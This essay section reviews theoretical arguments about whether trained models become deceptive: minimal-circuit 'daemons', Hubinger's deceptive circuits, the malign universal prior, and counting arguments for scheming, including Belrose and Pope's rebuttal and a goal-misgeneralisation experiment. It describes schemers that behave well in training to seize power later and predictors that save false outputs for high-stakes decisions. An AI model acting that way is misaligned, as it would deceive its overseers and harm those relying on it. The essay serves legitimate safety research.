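### Links that a reasoner cannot compute

How much a contradiction reveals about a reasoner depends on how hard it was to avoid. Dragonevskiy notes that determining whether a set of probabilities is fully coherent is NP-complete, whereas checking every group of up to, say, three related questions takes polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, no efficient reasoner can detect every contradiction.

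Suppose someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes, shows a reasoner the product, and asks whether the smaller prime ends in a 3. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so 25% is a sensible answer. In a separate conversation, the same person names the two primes, the smaller of which ends in a 7, and asks whether their product is the original number. The reasoner multiplies them and says yes. The two answers contradict each other, and the questioner could profit by betting against them. But if factoring is hard, the reasoner could not feasibly have answered the first question better. For the same reason, Garrabrant and colleagues count only efficient traders in the logical induction criterion.

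This excuse does not apply to the contradictions that Andrews and Sarkar found, because the links between their 14 questions require only addition, and GPT-OSS-120B's answers satisfied them when it received the questions together. When it received only one question, it evidently did not take the others into account. Its separate answers therefore do not faithfully report a single coherent set of probabilities, whether or not its activations contain one.

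A bounded reasoner that is scored only on its accuracy on separate questions may do best to leave some of its answers inconsistent, even when it could reconcile them, because the time may be better used elsewhere. To check an answer, a forecaster would have to think of related questions, answer them too and reconcile the results. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, averaging ten answers to the same question improved accuracy more than adjusting the answers to the nearest coherent probabilities did, although it left many contradictions in place.

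## Arguments from the optimum of an objective to the trained model

Tests of coherence start from a trained model and measure how far it is from an ideal reasoner. Several well-known arguments in AI safety go in the opposite direction:

1. Training selects models that score well on some objective.
2. The best or simplest program for this objective has property P.
3. Therefore a trained model will probably have property P.

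The conclusion follows only if the trained model resembles the best program in the respects relevant to P. For average predictions, some theorems establish this resemblance, such as the theorem that near-optimal estimators nearly agree. But in these arguments P usually concerns how a program works internally or what it does in rare situations, which average accuracy does not determine.

### The smallest circuit for a task

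In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked, in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an algorithm with an aim of its own. Suppose someone searches for an algorithm that predicted well in the past and uses it to predict the future. The search may return a daemon that predicts well only because the search discards bad predictors. When conditions change, the daemon may make false predictions that serve its aim. Christiano was fairly convinced that Solomonoff induction has this problem, because it allows unlimited computing time, but he suspected that the smallest circuit does not.

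A daemon has to work out whether predicting well serves its aim. A circuit with the answer "yes" built in can skip this reasoning, so it is smaller and can never decide otherwise. If the prediction takes 1,000,000 gates and the reasoning about whether to predict honestly takes another 5,000, the circuit that does both is not the smallest, because one that only predicts needs 5,000 fewer gates.

This argument requires an exact optimum. In the example, a search that accepts any circuit within 1% of the smallest size could still return the daemon. Developers also usually fix a network's size before training, so nothing in gradient descent directly favours removing 5,000 superfluous gates. Christiano did not claim that trained networks resemble smallest circuits. He thought the question itself mattered little, because nearly all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity, for example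 by using the same weights in many places. Reusing weights shortens a network's description without reducing its computation.

Nobody has proved this intuition. The daemon's reasoning might be too entangled with the prediction to separate, and in the extreme case cryptography could scramble the circuit without changing what it computes. A smaller circuit might then exist, but no efficient procedure could derive it from the scrambled one. Christiano concludes that a proof cannot consist of an efficient method for shrinking circuits that contain daemons. For the same reason, even a proof that the smallest circuits are safe might not help a developer whose network contains a daemon.

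### Many tasks combined into one

Hubinger (2019) argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the smallest circuits can be deceptive under certain assumptions. Hubinger uses "deceptive" for any model that generalises from its training in a harmful way.

Hubinger describes a task by its possible states, the probability of starting in each, the available actions and their effects, and a reward for each step. For a given set of tasks, C is the smallest circuit whose expected reward, averaged over the set, is at least B. Hubinger assumes that C solves each task by searching for a good policy and then running it, as a machine-learning program does when given labelled images and a new one to classify. He also assumes that C finds a deceptive policy for at least one task.

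The construction combines the set of tasks into a single task, which picks one of the original tasks at random and then runs only that task. Any circuit's expected reward on the combined task is therefore its average expected reward over the original tasks. The same circuits achieve B as before, so C is still the smallest of them. Since C is deceptive on one of the original tasks, it is deceptive in some states of the combined task.

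A comment on Hubinger's post points out that this proof uses no facts about deception or search. The proof transfers any property from a set of tasks to a single task, so the case for deception depends entirely on the proof's assumptions.

Another commenter asked why the smallest circuit would search for policies instead of having good ones built in. Hubinger answered that built-in policies need more gates for every additional task, while a learning procedure does not. If a learning procedure takes 10 million gates and each built-in policy takes 1,000, the learning procedure needs fewer gates for any set of more than 10,000 tasks. The commenter still expected good heuristics to need less computation than a search.

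If learning takes much less computation than the alternative, circuits somewhat larger than the smallest will also learn, so this part of the argument does not need an exact optimum. Whether the learned policy is deceptive depends on which policies the inner search tends to find. The search that uses the least computation may not find the policies that use the least, because finding those could take extra computation. So even if selecting small circuits eliminates daemons from the circuit itself, it may not eliminate them from the policies the circuit finds. Hubinger concludes that penalising computation cannot be a complete safeguard, but leaves open whether it could be part of one.

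### The claim that the universal prior is malign

The universal prior is the set of weights that Solomonoff's predictor gives to programs. Christiano argued in 2016 that it is "malign", and Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in detail:

1. The universal prior weights programs only by length, so a short program can run for any length of time without losing weight.
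2. Some short programs simulate whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
3. Some of these beings realise that a program could simulate their universe and output the state of some part of it. By controlling that part, they can use the program to make predictions about other universes.
4. They predict accurately until someone relies on the universal prior for an important decision, and then output whatever serves their aims.
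5. These programs are short enough to have substantial weight compared with honest programs that fit the same data.

The conclusion is that at important decisions, such beings control a substantial part of the predictor's probability.

Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule, to estimate how long a program must be to specify a universe. The rule takes about 6 bytes in a suitable programming language, and Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule that selects the output. He guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes are enough to specify a universe with intelligent life. Any program that reproduces the observations of someone making an important decision with the universal prior would need about a million bytes, so specifying a simulated universe would add little to its length.

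The beings can also concentrate their efforts, because each programming language gives a different universal prior and they can ignore priors that give their universe little weight. Xu suggests, again as a guess, that they might care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, and one decision in a thousand. This would multiply their influence in the remaining cases by 10^9 to 10^12, equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

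The argument is compatible with Solomonoff's error bound. Suppose the beings' program is 10 bits shorter than that of the true source, and both have predicted every symbol correctly so far. The odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favour of the beings' program. When the two first disagree, the mixture gives the true outcome a probability of about 0.001 and incurs a loss of about 10 bits, and the beings' program is ruled out. If the true source has a 1,000-bit program, the bound allows about 100 such errors. Even one could cause lasting harm if it affects an irreversible decision.

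One objection is that a program that predicts honestly and then switches must be longer than one that never switches. Xu replies that the program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and that the switch results from the reasoning of the beings who evolve there, not from an instruction in the program.

### Whether the simulated beings could do it

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, objects that beings in a computable universe cannot compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it. At most they can study people who use a computable approximation. A practical approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates whole galaxies before it outputs anything useful is extremely slow. The beings could therefore influence the universal prior, but not the kind of approximation used by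 anyone they could simulate.

The beings would also face a timing problem. If someone's predictor runs the beings' universe, a full simulation of that person must contain a slower copy of the beings. By the time their simulation reached the person's decision, the moment in their own history when the predictor reads their output would already have passed.

One reply to nostalgebraist is that the beings need only a rough understanding of the predictor. An expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will weigh the panel's advice without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist answers that small approximation errors can change the outcome completely. The beings' model of the predictor contains a cruder model of the beings, which contains a still cruder model of the predictor. Nobody has shown that the errors stay small or produced a formal model that would settle the matter.

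The same reply concedes that an induction algorithm using its computing power as efficiently as possible should have no daemons, because no program inside it could predict better than the alternatives. This would make malign programs a danger mainly for bounded predictors that fall well short of the optimum.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) gives another reason to take the argument more seriously. Solomonoff induction does not assume that a computer inside the world is running it. An honest hypothesis must therefore use some bits to specify where in the universe the observations come from, since the prior allows any location, even the inside of a star. A hypothesis in which beings simulate only decision makers saves some of these bits. But the beings' universe must also be simple, produce life fairly early and have computing power to spare, and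 the beings must want to influence other universes and may need to coordinate with rivals. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice.

Discussion of Wyeth's post turned to a version of the predictor that anyone could in principle run. It gives equal weight to all programs of up to N bits that finish within T steps, and has an error bound like Solomonoff's. One commenter pointed out that the time limit would usually exclude simulations of a universe like ours. The mixture may still contain a short program that is a clever predictor with aims of its own. The bound limits the total error but not when errors occur, so such a program could save its false predictions for important moments.

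### From the universal prior to a neural network

The original argument applies only to the exact universal mixture, or at least to a predictor that gives slow programs similar weight. Low average loss does not show that a network does this. Li and Teng's bounds imply that a network whose loss is very close to the mixture's can still predict quite differently in rare situations. It could lack one of the mixture's flaws or have flaws of its own.

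*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) raises a related problem for treating the universal prior as an ideal that real reasoners approach. Universal priors based on different programming languages come to agree as data accumulate, but their computable approximations do not always.

Some defenders, including Matolcsi (2024) in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, think Solomonoff induction is not essential to the argument. A review published with Xu's post argues that the danger could affect any powerful agent, including a neural network, if it prefers simple explanations of its own observations and is intelligent enough to work out who might be simulating it. The agent would only have to reason about another universe, not run one. This version requires a bias in the search rather than an optimum, but it also assumes that the agent would act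 on a highly speculative conclusion.

In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano argues more broadly that fitting a network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes the network generalise in ways that people would not endorse. Whether that prior favours anything like a daemon depends on the actual biases of training.

### Counting possible goals

Arguments about "scheming" address those biases more directly. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* contains a counting argument that runs roughly as follows:

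1. A capable model with almost any long-term goal could perform well in training, because doing so would help it to pursue that goal later.
2. Few goals would make a model perform well for any other reason.
3. Nothing else is known that would make training favour those few.
4. Therefore training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, which concludes only that the possibility deserves substantial weight. Neither version requires a single best program. Many models may have equally low loss, and the argument concerns which of them training selects.

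Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Their example is adding two four-digit numbers. There are 10^8 possible questions and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set in one experiment had 992 questions. Of all the tables of answers that fit those 992, only about one in 10^(185 million) is right on at least half of the remaining questions, but networks trained on this task do generalise.

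Networks that fail to generalise exist too. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do badly on new examples. These networks had near-perfect accuracy on the training data but less than 53% on test data, where guessing would give 50%. Their weights were often close to those of an ordinary network with 98.5% test accuracy. Ordinary training avoids these solutions, so the number of solutions of each kind does not by itself determine which kind training finds.

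Defenders of counting arguments answer that one should count programs or settings of the weights, not tables of answers. Suppose all programs are 100 bits long. A rule that takes 20 bits leaves 80 free, so 2^80 programs implement it, while a rule that takes 60 bits has only 2^40. The simpler rule is about a trillion times as common. If one counts this way, most programs that fit the addition data may well generalise, and the parody fails.

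Steven Byrnes made a similar point in a comment on the post, describing counting and simplicity as two forms of the same argument. A program that picks its goal at random is shorter than one that specifies a particular goal, but a schemer also needs machinery to plan ahead and conceal its intentions. Suppose that specifying the intended goal takes 30 bits and the extra machinery for scheming takes d bits, though nobody has measured either number for a real network. If each bit halves a program's weight, all schemers together outweigh the intended model by 1,024 to 1 when d is 20, and the intended model outweighs them by the same factor when d is 40. Byrnes argues that a very capable AI would already be able to plan and deceive, which would make d small.

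The comparison with overfitting does not necessarily refute the hazy version. Someone who knew nothing about SGD might reasonably have assigned overfitting a substantial probability, and the fact that networks generalise does not directly show which goals they acquire. Belrose and Pope reply that the hazy version does not support any particular probability of scheming without a principle for assigning probabilities to "ways" of becoming a schemer.

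The dispute resumed in later comments on the post. An online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that an AI might pursue something other than what its developers trained it for "because there are many ways to perform well in training". One commenter objected that this is the wrong way to reason about neural networks. Another replied that under any reasonable weighting, unwanted generalisations far outnumber wanted ones. The first commenter then asked why that argument would not also rule out image classifiers and helpful assistants.

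### What kind of simplicity training favours

All these arguments depend on what "simple" means for gradient descent. The staircase experiments suggest that training favours functions it can build up from terms with few variables. Having a short program does not make a function simple in this sense, since parities of many bits and pseudorandom functions have short programs, yet gradient descent on ordinary networks fails to find them.

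Belrose and Pope point to a bias towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. Parity is at the opposite extreme, since flipping any input bit changes its output. They argue that this bias counts against scheming, because a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when subtle cues suggest it could succeed. They also describe deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, which would have difficulty with long chains of if-then reasoning.

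This evidence is indirect. Networks can learn abrupt changes in output when the data require them, as when the word "not" reverses the right answer to a question. A schemer might also be simple when described by its goal, even though its behaviour changes abruptly. And a model that writes out its reasoning can reason through many more steps than a single pass through its layers allows.

A comment on the post mentions a more direct experiment, by Langosco and colleagues. In a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, an agent trained to collect it learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels was enough to correct this. The agent learned an unintended goal when the data did not distinguish it from the intended one, which supports the worry behind counting arguments. But when trained on the corrected data, it did not learn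 any of the many stranger rules that also fitted. The agent was far too limited to scheme, so the experiment doesn't test whether training produces scheming.

### Limits and training paths

Hubinger defends studying ideal limits by arguing that experiments with current models cannot reveal problems that appear only in much more capable ones. He acknowledges that studying the limit can miss problems that occur only in weaker systems. One reply to nostalgebraist compares idealised predictors to worst-case analysis of running times, which is often a good guide to real programs once one corrects for known differences.

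Some evidence suggests that stronger training moves networks towards short programs. In the epiplexity experiments, networks with enough compute probably found the short rule behind a cellular automaton. If this is typical, results about the simplest program may become more relevant as training improves. But that rule accounts for all the data, and the experiments do not show which program training selects when several fit equally well.

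Belrose and Pope's examples concern that case. Goldstein's networks fit the training data almost perfectly, so lowering the training loss further would hardly distinguish them from networks that generalise. The starting weights, the architecture and the path that gradient descent takes determine which kind of network training produces. The path may also be harmful, since a model could acquire an unintended goal early in training and keep it because the model behaves well enough in all later training.

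Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting arguments removes one reason to expect schemers, but justifying a figure this low also requires evidence that training disfavours them. The draft essay *How likely are malign priors over objectives* agrees that inductive biases determine which model training produces when several would behave identically in training, and that researchers do not understand these biases well.
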